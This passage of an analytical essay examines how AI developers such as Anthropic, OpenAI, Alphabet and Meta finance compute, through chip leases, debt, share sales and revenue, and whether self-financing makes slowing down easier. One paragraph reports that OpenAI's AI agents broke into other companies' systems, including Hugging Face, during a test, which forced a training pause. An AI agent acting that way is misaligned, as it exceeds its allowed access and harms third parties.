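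These contracts also show that only part of the money can be going in a circle. Amazon's $8 billion investment could not have funded $110 billion in purchases. Most of the money must come from Anthropic's customers or other investors, so Amazon has a strong interest in Anthropic's ability to pay.

A supplier's second profit also depends on having capacity that it could not easily sell to someone else. When compute is scarce, a hyperscaler can rent the same chips to another customer at a similar margin, so its investment brings little extra profit. Anthropic's high payments for short-term compute suggest that capacity was scarce in 2026. The incentive Grogan describes would be stronger in a glut, when owners of empty data centres needed customers.

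*The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025) suggests that the margins may be overstated. Technology companies spread the cost of their computing equipment over five or six years, but the paper estimates that AI chips remain useful for only one to three. Suppose a hyperscaler pays $6 billion for chips and rents them out for $2 billion a year, with no other costs. It would make a profit of $1 billion a year if the chips lasted six years, but would only break even if they lasted three. The paper's estimate of the chips' useful life may be too low, since lenders were willing to finance Anthropic's five-year lease of Google's chips.

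The same paper compares these deals with the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, when equipment makers lent customers billions of dollars to buy their products. These suppliers pushed for growth as long as they expected to be paid, and they suffered heavy losses when the customers failed and the loans went bad.

Microsoft was more careful. By 2024 OpenAI wanted more capacity than Microsoft would build for it, and in January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's compute. An investor that sold compute had therefore limited its own spending, which contradicts Grogan's claim that discipline disappears entirely. But OpenAI turned to others, including the software company Oracle and SoftBank, and kept growing.

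### Whether earnings buy the freedom to slow down

If investors push for speed, a company that lives on its own earnings should find it easier to be cautious, because it can delay a model for more testing without worrying about the next funding round. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed only in part. He thought Anthropic sometimes did the right thing when doing so hurt the company and sometimes did not, and that circumstances had sometimes forced its decisions.

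Investors are only one of the reasons a company might not slow down. Let g be the value that managers place on a slower pace, c what they expect to lose to competitors if they slow down alone, and p what they expect investors to make them pay for it. They slow down only if g is greater than c + p. Self-financing removes p, so it changes the decision only when

c < g ≤ c + p.

Suppose managers value a slowdown at $5 billion and expect investors to make them pay $3 billion for it. If they would also lose $4 billion to competitors, they will slow down only if they don't need the investors. With a $10 billion loss to competitors, they won't slow down either way.

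Anthropic's statements suggest that competition is a larger obstacle to pausing than investors are. Its safety policy once committed it to pause under some conditions. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that the company removed this commitment in February 2026, the same month it raised $30 billion. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The timing is also consistent with investor pressure, but the reason Kaplan gave was competition.

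By October, Anthropic had reported its first quarterly operating profit and had a great deal of cash, yet it took much the same position in its prospectus. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as a refusal to slow down unilaterally. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, but it would go further only if the rest of the industry did too. He also found that Anthropic's main business plan was to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if the plan failed.

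A prospectus is a poor guide to a company's willingness to sacrifice profit, because the company writes it for people who are about to buy shares. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was playing down both the dangers of AI and the costs it would accept to reduce them. If so, seeking outside money still influenced how the company talked about caution. But Amodei had set out the same division in September, in an essay for a general audience. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators and left limits on the pace of progress to agreements among companies and governments.

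Anthropic has also said that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so, according to Lawfare. In November, Amodei announced some initial voluntary steps towards five principles he wanted governments to adopt, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Earnings may have made these steps easier, but the steps are still far short of a decision to let competitors overtake Anthropic.

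A company that slows down alone cannot gain much time. If it is L months ahead and slows to a fraction s of its rivals' pace, its lead will last L / (1 − s) months. A developer with a one-month lead that works at three-quarters of its rivals' pace will be caught in four months, having delayed its own progress by one month. Stopping completely gains the same one month. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a LessWrong post, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic's lead to be shorter than a month when it matters. Amodei thought that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk, but Anthropic could not gain that much time alone without falling behind, however much revenue it had.

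Falling behind may even hurt a self-financed company more, because customers react faster than shareholders. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026, according to Huxiu, and then by about 47% in the third quarter, to the $17.0 billion reported by Rijo. Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown partly to Anthropic's models having lost ground to OpenAI's for a period, although seasonal demand may also have contributed. An investor may support a company through a bad year, but many of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice.

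Anthropic also put growth ahead of staying profitable after making its first profits. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on short-term compute and, according to Rijo, had an operating loss of $567 million. Some of that compute served customers, so the spending doesn't measure how quickly Anthropic wanted to train new models.

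OpenAI paused its model training while it still depended on investors. In July 2026, its AI agents broke into the systems of other companies, including the AI firm Hugging Face, during a test. Altman said the incident had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Reliance on outside money did not prevent the pause, although a brief stop after an accident is a much smaller sacrifice than a lasting decision to train more slowly.

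Axios described the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would prefer that everyone slow down but would be worse off slowing down alone. That month more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Fortune (2026) listed senior signatories from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Meta and Google earn large incomes from advertising. If having its own money were enough to make a company cautious, their staff would have had less reason than OpenAI's to ask for help.

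Earnings would matter more if the companies reached an agreement. They would then lose little to competitors, and investors could become the main obstacle, particularly for a company that had promised them rapid growth. A self-financing developer could keep to the agreement even if its investors objected. A Lawfare article warns that uncertainty about competition law discourages developers from cooperating on safety, so companies may not reach an agreement without the government's permission.

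### When investors expect poor returns

Supporters of outside funding can reply that even impatient investors stop paying when they expect to lose money. The Information's *Anthropic’s Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation* describes a private meeting at which Anthropic reported slower growth to potential investors before its share sale. Some of them left expecting the company to restrain its valuation target. At a lower valuation, a company must sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. A developer that wants to avoid this may spend less.

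This restraint would also affect a careful developer. If a company delayed a profitable model for six months of safety tests, its revenue would disappoint investors, who could not easily tell the delay from a failure and might move their money to a faster rival. Investors who judge only by returns can slow the whole industry when its products sell badly, but while sales are good they tend to favour whichever company takes the fewest precautions.

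Investors can check scaling earlier than revenue can, because they act on what they expect. If customers are about to lose interest in larger models, outside investors may notice and refuse to fund the next training run. A self-financing developer can still pay for that run from sales of its last successful model, and may discover the problem only after spending the money.

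## The view that capital markets still hold the purse

Managers can ignore sceptical investors only while their company's cash covers their plans. By late 2026, even Alphabet, Google's parent company and one of the most profitable businesses in the world, could no longer fund its plans from its own cash. On this view, if Alphabet cannot pay for its own expansion, no leading AI developer can. Developers depend less on venture investors than they once did, but more on lenders, the companies that own their chips and buildings, and the stock market. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, wrote that the health of the AI boom depends on the "continued kindness of capital markets".

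### Spending more than the richest companies earn

Tom's Hardware put the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at about $410 billion in 2025. The plans Fortune listed in October 2026 totaled as much as $740 billion for that year. Income has not grown as fast. Alphabet's operating cash flow, for example, grew by 13% in the first nine months of 2026, while its capital spending more than doubled.

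| Company and period | Operating cash flow | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2025 | $164.7 billion | $91.4 billion | $73.3 billion |
| Alphabet, first nine months of 2026 | $127.1 billion | $132.0 billion | −$4.8 billion |
| Alphabet, third quarter of 2026 | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta, 2025 | $115.8 billion | $72.2 billion | $43.6 billion |
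| Meta, third quarter of 2026 | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |

The Alphabet figures come from the quarterly accounts in Rijo (2026), *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, and the figures for Meta's latest quarter come from Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). The problem is wider than these two companies. Ehsan (2026) reported in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* that the five biggest technology companies could no longer cover their spending from operations alone.

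Some of Alphabet's shortfall may be temporary. Rijo calculated that changes in working capital, such as unpaid customer bills and a growing stock of goods, lowered third-quarter free cash flow by $21.2 billion relative to the same quarter of 2025. Without that swing, free cash flow would have been about $12 billion. But it was also negative in the second quarter, and Alphabet expects to spend about $300 billion in 2027. If its operating cash flow kept growing at 13% a year, it would reach roughly $210 billion in 2027, about $90 billion less than that spending.

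Alphabet raised money well before it ran short. In June 2026 it announced that it had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares, including $10 billion to the investment group Berkshire Hathaway, according to *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). It also borrowed $28.7 billion in the third quarter. Its long-term debt grew almost sixfold in a year, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026).

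In *Funding as the new AI bottleneck*, AllianceBernstein fund managers Blickman and Feuerman argued that Alphabet sold shares because it considered the spending too large and too uncertain to pay for with only its own cash and more debt, not because it was in distress. They thought Berkshire mainly contributed patience and reputation, which made it cheaper for Alphabet to raise the money. Berkshire's $10 billion was less than 1% of Alphabet's market value, so it gave Berkshire very little power over how Alphabet spends.

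These figures show that Alphabet needs outside money to grow as fast as it wants, but not that investors could make it shrink. Without outside money, Alphabet could still have spent about $127 billion in the first nine months of 2026, far more than in all of 2025. Meta is in a similar position, with more than $82 billion in cash and securities when its free cash flow turned negative. If investors refused to provide more money, both companies would have to slow their expansion, but they could keep building at close to the 2026 rate.

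### A chip lease, step by step

Anthropic has much less income than Alphabet and relies on leases such as the one for Google's AI chips, in which a separate company borrows the money. In spring 2026 the press put that deal at about $36 billion. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, found no public confirmation on 4 June that the deal had closed. It closed within days, at $34.5 billion of debt and $0.8 billion of equity, according to Bloomberg's reporting as relayed by 董, in *标杆“芯片融资”交易*. The deal needed agreement from several parties in turn:

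1. Anthropic agreed to lease the chips for five years. Google and Broadcom, which design them together, could have refused and kept the chips for other customers.
2. Atlas SP Partners, part of the investment firm Apollo, put in the $0.8 billion of equity and became the owner of the new company. Without an owner willing to take the first loss, the lenders would have had less protection.
3. Broadcom guaranteed most of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. If it had refused, lenders would have wanted more interest or lent less.
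4. Banks lent $6 billion at one percentage point above the US government's borrowing rate, and insurers and other institutions lent most of the rest. Any of them could have declined, as could the investors who lent without Broadcom's protection.
5. The first lenders sold about half of the debt to other institutions. If those buyers had refused, the first lenders would have had less room for the next deal.
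6. The new company draws the money as the chips arrive, buys them and passes them to Anthropic. Epoch AI expected it to have drawn about $24 billion by summer 2027. By this stage the lenders have committed themselves, and a change of mind about AI gives them no right to stop.
7. Anthropic pays rent, which the new company uses to repay the lenders.

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. Suppose the company then owes $20 billion to the protected lenders and $3 billion to the others, and the chips sell for $12 billion. The protected lenders get all $12 billion, and Broadcom pays them the remaining $8 billion. The other lenders get nothing unless the chips sell for more than $20 billion.

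Separate lenders finance the buildings that house the chips. The developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75% to build a data centre at the Lake Mariner site. It rents the space for ten years to the cloud company Fluidstack, which supplies it to Anthropic. Google guarantees part of the rent. The lenders provided the money before construction began, so they could have prevented it by refusing to lend.

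This arrangement gives more people a chance to refuse than a venture round does, but nearly all of those chances come before the chips arrive. Broadcom's guarantee gives the protected lenders less reason to examine Anthropic closely. Broadcom has more reason to do so, but it earns money when Anthropic takes more chips.

### What happens when lenders hesitate

The next deal was almost twice as large and came close to failing. On 26 October 2026, KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* carried a Reuters report that three banks and the investment firm Blackstone would finance $63 billion of chips and networking equipment for Anthropic. 董's *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资！*, which draws on reports in the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg, describes weeks of argument before the announcement. Interest rates had risen, and some of the banks considered leaving because they thought they would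 be paid too little for the risk. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spent the last weekend negotiating with them, and they stayed after he agreed to higher interest and stronger protection against losses.

Blackstone also wanted a high return on its part of the financing, which Broadcom did not guarantee. Chang (2026) had reported the terms a week earlier in *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return*. Nothing in these accounts suggests that any lender asked Anthropic to train a smaller model or test it for longer. The lenders objected to the price and the risk, and Broadcom responded with money and guarantees.

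Higher interest does surprisingly little to discourage a five-year lease. If the rent repays the whole price of the chips, P, in five equal yearly payments at an interest rate i, each payment is

P × i / (1 − (1 + i)⁻⁵).

The annual rent on $63 billion of chips would be about $15.0 billion at 6% interest and $16.6 billion at 10%. Anthropic would pay only 11% more at the higher rate because most of the rent repays the price of the chips, not interest. A developer that expects its next model to be very profitable would probably accept the increase. Lenders can slow training much more by refusing loans than by raising interest rates.

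Outright refusals have so far affected weaker borrowers. The Wall Street Journal reported that Morgan Stanley struggled to sell about $300 million of bonds for a Kansas City data centre operated by Lambda, a smaller cloud company, even after roughly doubling the yield. Lenders often doubt that AI chips will stay useful for long, and they worry that a few large customers account for most of the demand. Executives from Lambda and two similar companies disputed both points in a sponsored panel published by The Information, but all three companies need to convince lenders to fund them.

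A general shortage of credit would affect Anthropic through its suppliers. Yicai's *Anthropic更新招股书* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's amended prospectus, says that about $213.8 billion of its commitments, almost a quarter of the total, come with termination rights or conditions. Some of these commitments depend on partners obtaining finance. Anthropic warned that tighter credit could delay or reduce the data-centre capacity, or make it more expensive. The terms also partly protect Anthropic, because it would not have to pay for some of the data centres its partners failed to build.

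Suppliers can also replace some of the missing credit. Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion through notes that can convert into shares, according to Dina (2026), in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*. The loan could cover about a third of a $125.2 billion chip lease. But it would help little in a crisis, because some defaults could make much of the lease payable at once, and Anthropic could use the loan only to a limited extent to pay it. Moody's, the credit-rating agency, warned that backing several such deals within a short period would increase Broadcom's own risk.

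Epoch AI doubted in August that finance would soon limit the growth of compute. Lenders provided nearly $50 billion for a programme that Anthropic had announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and revenue has since grown several times over. The October deal supports Epoch AI's view, because lenders eventually provided $63 billion, although they demanded better terms first. They committed the money before deliveries were due to begin in 2027, so a credit squeeze in late 2026 would mostly affect computers arriving after the ones already financed.

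### What debt makes managers do

A company that borrows must pay fixed amounts on fixed dates. If it misses a payment, lenders can take it to court, and the managers may lose their jobs. Shareholders cannot insist on being paid, so Jensen thought debt would discipline managers with surplus cash more than a promise of dividends would. Leases that the company cannot cancel have much the same effect.

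This helps to explain why Alphabet sold so many shares. Blickman and Feuerman pointed out that shareholders can absorb delays, idle computers and disappointing returns without a payment coming due. Debt is better suited to projects with predictable income, such as a power line, than to chips that may soon be out of date. The companies with the best access to shareholders' money can avoid debt, the strictest form of market discipline.

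Lenders do discourage some gambles. Suppose a developer owes $10 billion next year and has two plans. The cautious plan is certain to bring in $12 billion, and the other has an even chance of bringing in $20 billion or nothing. Shareholders would have $2 billion left under the cautious plan but $5 billion on average under the gamble, because the lenders bear much of the loss if it fails. Lenders would receive their full $10 billion under the cautious plan but only $5 billion on average under the gamble, so they have good reason to insist on terms that rule it out.

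Lenders, however, are cautious about repayment, and releasing a dangerous model may be the surest way to repay them. If a new model would help criminals attack computer networks but would also sell well immediately, lenders would benefit from an early release. Fixed payments can also make a delay more expensive. A developer that leased $63 billion of chips at 6% would owe about $7.5 billion in rent during a six-month pause for safety tests, whether or not the chips earned anything, while one that had bought the same chips with shareholders' money would owe nothing.

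Debt could slow the growth of capabilities in a bad year, because managers who owe fixed payments would probably cut research before service to customers. But they might also cut safety research, and the pressure to cut would be greatest at the developer with the weakest sales, which may not be the most reckless one.

### Meta's founder and the stock market

Stockholders cannot demand repayment, but they can sell their shares. Meta's experience in 2022 and 2023 is a test of how much selling matters. The company paid for its investments mainly from advertising income, so shareholders could not cut off its funding. They also could not dismiss its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, because he held a majority of the votes.

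In October 2022 Brad Gerstner of Altimeter, an investment firm that owned about 0.1% of Meta, published an open letter to Zuckerberg called *Time to Get Fit*. Gerstner asked him to cut staff costs by at least 20%, reduce yearly capital spending from $30 billion to $25 billion, and limit spending on the metaverse, a planned network of virtual worlds, to $5 billion a year. Two days later Meta said it expected to raise capital spending to between $34 billion and $39 billion in 2023. The shares fell by about 24% the next day.

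Zuckerberg then changed course. In November he laid off 11,000 people, about 13% of the staff. He later promised a "year of efficiency" and lowered the forecast for capital spending, and the shares rose 23% in a day. In March 2023 he announced another 10,000 job cuts. Meta's capital spending for 2023 was about $28 billion, $4 billion less than the year before and well below its original plan.

A low share price can hurt a company that isn't selling shares. Meta paid many of its staff partly in stock, so when the price fell it had to give them more shares or accept that some would leave. Zuckerberg also lost a large part of his fortune. But Meta's revenue was falling at the same time, and its free cash flow in the third quarter of 2022 was only $173 million. Zuckerberg told staff that he had wrongly expected the pandemic surge in online business to last. A sensible manager might have made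 many of the same cuts without a letter or a fall in the share price.

Zuckerberg also kept funding the metaverse, the project he cared about most. The division responsible for it lost $13.7 billion in 2022 and $16.1 billion in 2023. Meta's capital spending recovered as investors became enthusiastic about AI, reaching $72.2 billion in 2025. In 2026 Altimeter co-led Anthropic's $65 billion funding round, as Smalera reported. The firm that had asked Meta to spend less was therefore helping to pay for one of the largest expansions in the industry.

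Meta responded quite differently when its shares fell 7% in October 2026 after it reported negative free cash flow. It had just raised the lower end of its spending forecast for the year from $130 billion to $135 billion, about five times what it had spent in 2023, and said that it expected "to continue investing aggressively". Meta also plans to create non-voting shares in January 2027, which Phillips noted it could sell to raise money without weakening Zuckerberg's control.

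Alphabet's shares fell much further, by nearly 13% in a day, erasing more than $500 billion of market value, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026). Alphabet had confirmed its spending plans along with its results. In 2022 Meta took two weeks to make its first large cuts and several months to settle on a lower budget, so either company could still change its plans. The 2022 case suggests, however, that the stock market restrains a founder most when the business is doing badly, but in autumn 2026 Meta's revenue was growing by 26% a year.

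### The autumn 2026 repricing

Investors became more doubtful about both OpenAI and Anthropic that autumn. OpenAI sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion but had to accept $1.25 trillion (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). It also cut its target for the round from about $30 billion to $20 billion because some investors reduced their commitments as AI shares fell, according to Dina (2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). The valuation investors discussed for Anthropic before its initial public offering fell from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, according to Yicai.

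| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation in the previous round | $852 billion (March 2026) | $965 billion (May 2026) |
| Valuation first discussed for autumn | $1.4 trillion | about $2 trillion |
| Lower valuation | $1.25 trillion | about $1.5 trillion |
| Money raised | $11 billion by early November | about $81 billion |

At the lower prices, the companies had to sell only slightly larger stakes to raise the same amount. A company that raises K at a valuation of V, counting the new money, sells a fraction K / V of itself. To raise $20 billion, OpenAI would have sold 1.4% of the company at the valuation it first sought, and 1.6% at the lower one. The lower valuation was still almost 50% above the March figure given in AiSeek's *OpenAI cuts proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion* (2026).

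The smaller amount of money matters more because OpenAI, which had raised $122 billion in March, still spends more than it earns and cannot easily replace missing investment with income. Investors from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue led the autumn round, and OpenAI also planned to approach wealthy families, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). The round was still open in early November. Such a company may have to choose between expanding more slowly and turning to less familiar funders, and OpenAI at first looked for more funders.

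Anthropic's share sale went much better. The Associated Press reported that the company sold about $81 billion of shares on 19 November, in the largest initial public offering on record. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, so investors did get the lower price. The shares dipped below that price within a week, but by 4 December they stood about 45% above it, according to Fortune. Investors doubted Anthropic's value for a few weeks, but those doubts are not known to have deprived it of any money it needed.

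Bond buyers will get to judge the $63 billion lease early in 2027, when the banks behind it intend to sell about $21 billion of bonds to reduce their own risk. The banks have promised Anthropic's chip company a limit on its interest rate, so if rates have risen sharply by then, they will have to sell the bonds at a loss or keep the loans. Either way, Anthropic would still get these chips, but the banks would be less able or less willing to finance the next lease.

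## What the accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI show

Anthropic now earns enough to cover its cash running costs, but OpenAI does not. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in about $1.18 for every dollar it spent, and OpenAI took in about 48 cents. These figures exclude some non-cash costs, such as stock-based pay, and the two companies may not exclude exactly the same ones.

### Revenue and compute since 2023

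At the start of 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had combined annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of $2.1 billion. By August 2026 it had grown fiftyfold to $105 billion, according to Epoch AI. Their spending on compute grew at a similar pace. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put Anthropic's at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's spending roughly quadrupled each year, while OpenAI's tripled.

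Outsiders long had to rely on leaks for most of these numbers. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) carried a Bloomberg report on leaked documents for Anthropic's prospective investors, which gave revenue of $4.73 billion for the first quarter and more than $11.5 billion for the second. The accounts Anthropic published in the autumn match both numbers. OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from press reports and outside estimates.

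In the table, "company" marks Anthropic's own accounts, which are unaudited for 2026, and "calculated" marks sums based on them. Dashes mark gaps.

| Company and period | Revenue | Compute | Operating result and cash | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | – | $0.4 billion | – | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | – | −$5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation | leaked projection |
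| Anthropic, first quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | −$1.7 billion | calculated |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | +$1.0 billion | company |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion (serving about $2.4 billion, research about $6.5 billion) | −$0.7 billion; cash from operations +$3.9 billion | company; research share calculated |
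| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | −$0.6 billion | company |
| OpenAI, start of 2025 | $5 billion annualised | – | – | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | $13 billion annualised | – | – | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | about $10 billion | – | −$10.9 billion, adjusted | press reports |

Anthropic's 2025 figures are its own "optimistic" projections from December 2025, which Epoch AI took from The Information. OpenAI's 2025 figures come from Epoch AI's company data.

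The two companies count revenue slightly differently. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic, First Read* that when a customer buys Claude through a cloud company's marketplace, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue. If the customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $20 of costs, while a company that counted only its own share would record $80 of revenue. The profit is the same either way, but Anthropic's revenue looks a quarter larger. Axios reported in October 2026 that a widely repeated figure of $70 billion for OpenAI's annualised revenue also used this method, and that the figure was about $50 billion without it.

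### How much goes to research

Press reports on Anthropic's research compute in the first half of 2026 are inconsistent. Kahn reported $9.7 billion of computing costs for research besides the $2.4 billion for serving customers, a total of $12.1 billion. But Anthropic's entire bill for compute and infrastructure in those six months was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

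The $9.7 billion is probably the whole research and development budget, including researchers' pay and shares. Anthropic's operating costs for the half-year were about $17.0 billion, so a research budget of that size would leave a plausible $4.9 billion for sales, administration and everything else.

Subtracting the $2.4 billion cost of serving customers from the compute bill leaves about $6.5 billion for research, or 73% of the bill. This fits Downing's estimate that serving customers took less than a third. The result is approximate because some of the $2.4 billion may have paid for things other than compute, such as customer support.

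After paying to serve its customers, Anthropic had about $13.9 billion of revenue left, roughly twice what it spent on research compute. Customers were therefore paying for the development of future models as well as for the ones they used.

### Why the third quarter looked worse

Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter, but its compute costs rose faster, from 48% of revenue to 58%, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026).

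Anthropic gave two main reasons for the swing from a $974 million operating profit to a $567 million loss. It had bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute and recorded a $2.0 billion charge for matching its employees' donations. The charge used no cash, as Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026) noted. Without the charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

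The company also publishes a ratio that it calls compute efficiency, which is revenue divided by spending on compute. Tully reported that it was below 0.7 in the last quarter of 2025 and 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter it fell to 1.72. How high the ratio has to be depends on the company's other costs. If these take a share o of revenue, the company breaks even when the ratio equals

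1 / (1 − o).

*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's adjusted profit margin, which excludes share-based pay and the donation charges, was 15% in that quarter. Compute took 58% of revenue, and other costs took the remaining 27%. With other costs at that share, Anthropic needed a ratio of revenue to compute costs of 1.37 to break even on this adjusted basis, and its actual ratio was about 1.72.

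Lower prices explain a small part of the fall. Nolan reported that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, the ratio would have been 1.78.

The short-term contracts probably mattered more. Anthropic did not say what percentage more they cost. If they cost 50% more, buying the same capacity under long contracts would have saved $1.7 billion and kept the ratio at about 2.07. If they cost only 20% more, that would explain less than half of the fall in the ratio, and the rest would need another cause, such as extra research.

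Anthropic plans to replace the short-term compute with cheaper capacity from Anthropic Direct, its programme for data centres that others run exclusively for it. Until those data centres open, Anthropic must either pay high prices for compute or turn some customers away. TechCrunch, which Dina cites, expected the lower ratio to be temporary.

Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). $94 billion of this was an accounting adjustment for its convertible notes. The notes rose in value with the company's shares, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss although it paid no cash.

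*Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) attributed the third quarter's net loss of $23.3 billion largely to computing costs, but Nolan attributed most of it to the notes. Nolan must be right, because computing costs are included in the operating loss, which was only $0.6 billion.

### Cash and the November share sale

Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash during the first half of 2026. Adding the third quarter's adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion gives a rough estimate of $6.5 billion in operating cash flow for the nine months. The true figure could differ by a few billion dollars, depending on when customers paid and when bills came due. In the first half, for example, cash from operations was $2.3 billion higher than adjusted profit.

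According to Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI have owned very little of the hardware they use. But Tully reported that Anthropic now plans to buy the chips for some of its dedicated data centres, and that chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost. These purchases could turn Anthropic's free cash flow negative even if its sales stay strong.

Tully found that Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, while Mowshowitz put the figure at $131 billion. Nolan's figure of $146.6 billion for the end of September is higher because it includes a credit line that Anthropic could still draw on. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had used up only about $10 billion of the $141 billion it had raised since it began. Most of its investors' money had therefore not yet paid for any training, although it probably helped persuade suppliers to sign long contracts with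 a young company.

Anthropic nevertheless went public in November. The Associated Press reported that the offering raised $81 billion from the sale of 980 million shares at $83 each. Anthropic received only part of this money, because its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists existing shareholders as sellers alongside the company, and they keep the proceeds from their own shares. If they supplied a quarter of the shares, for example, Anthropic received about $61 billion before fees.

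Anthropic had enough savings that it could have waited to raise money, so investors who wanted to attach conditions would have had little leverage that month. OpenAI was raising money in the same season and could not have waited long.

### Commitments of $895.4 billion

The savings look smaller beside what Anthropic has promised to spend. In early November it reported $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Rijo found that the part owed to Google's cloud business had risen from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in a week, and a later amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion.

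EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments that the $895.4 billion total leaves out. But Anthropic may never have to pay some of that total, because some contracts include termination rights and financing conditions.

The payments are also uneven. About $69.8 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. Rubio-Licht reported that about $448 billion falls due before the end of 2030, and that leaves an average of about $116 billion a year after the first year.

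A simple calculation shows how much revenue the first year requires. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.956 billion, which is $67.8 billion over a full year. That is $2 billion less than the commitments alone, before Anthropic pays for anything else. If D is the commitments due and o is again the share of revenue that other costs take, the revenue needed to break even is

D / (1 − o).

With D at $69.8 billion and o at 27%, Anthropic needs about $96 billion in revenue over the next four quarters, 41% more than its annualized third-quarter revenue. To reach that total, revenue would have to grow by about 14% in each of those quarters, compared with 47% in the third quarter.

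The calculation assumes that Anthropic buys no compute beyond its commitments, pays them in full and on time, and keeps its other costs at 27% of revenue. It also leaves out taxes, interest income and equipment that Anthropic buys outside these contracts. Changing some of the assumptions moves the answer considerably:

| Assumption | Revenue needed in the year to September 2027 | Increase over third-quarter rate |
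|---|---|---|
| Original example | $96 billion | 41% |
| Other costs fall to 20% of revenue | $87 billion | 29% |
| Anthropic buys another $10 billion of compute | $109 billion | 61% |
| Anthropic buys another $20 billion of compute | $123 billion | 81% |

Lower costs are plausible, because other costs fell from about 33% of revenue in the second quarter to 27% in the third. These costs totaled $4.6 billion in the third quarter, of which only about $0.6 billion was cash pay for staff, based on the personnel figures Dina reported. If much of the rest is the cloud companies' share of marketplace sales, it will rise and fall with revenue.

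Anthropic could plausibly buy extra compute too. The last line of the table shows what it would spend if it kept buying $5 billion of short-term compute every quarter on top of the commitments.

If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would fall about $20 billion short in the first year. Its savings could easily cover the shortfall, but the larger payments in later years would use them up much faster.

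### How far each company pays for itself

On a cash basis, Anthropic's revenue covers its present costs, including research. By the stricter measure of operating profit, it lost about $1.3 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but it would have made a profit without the $2.0 billion donation charge. Anthropic could have continued at its present size without more money from investors.

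It is harder to judge whether revenue also pays for growth. Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute more than tripled between the end of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, but the company still made an adjusted profit in the last two of those quarters. By the strict definition, it was therefore self-financing for about half a year.

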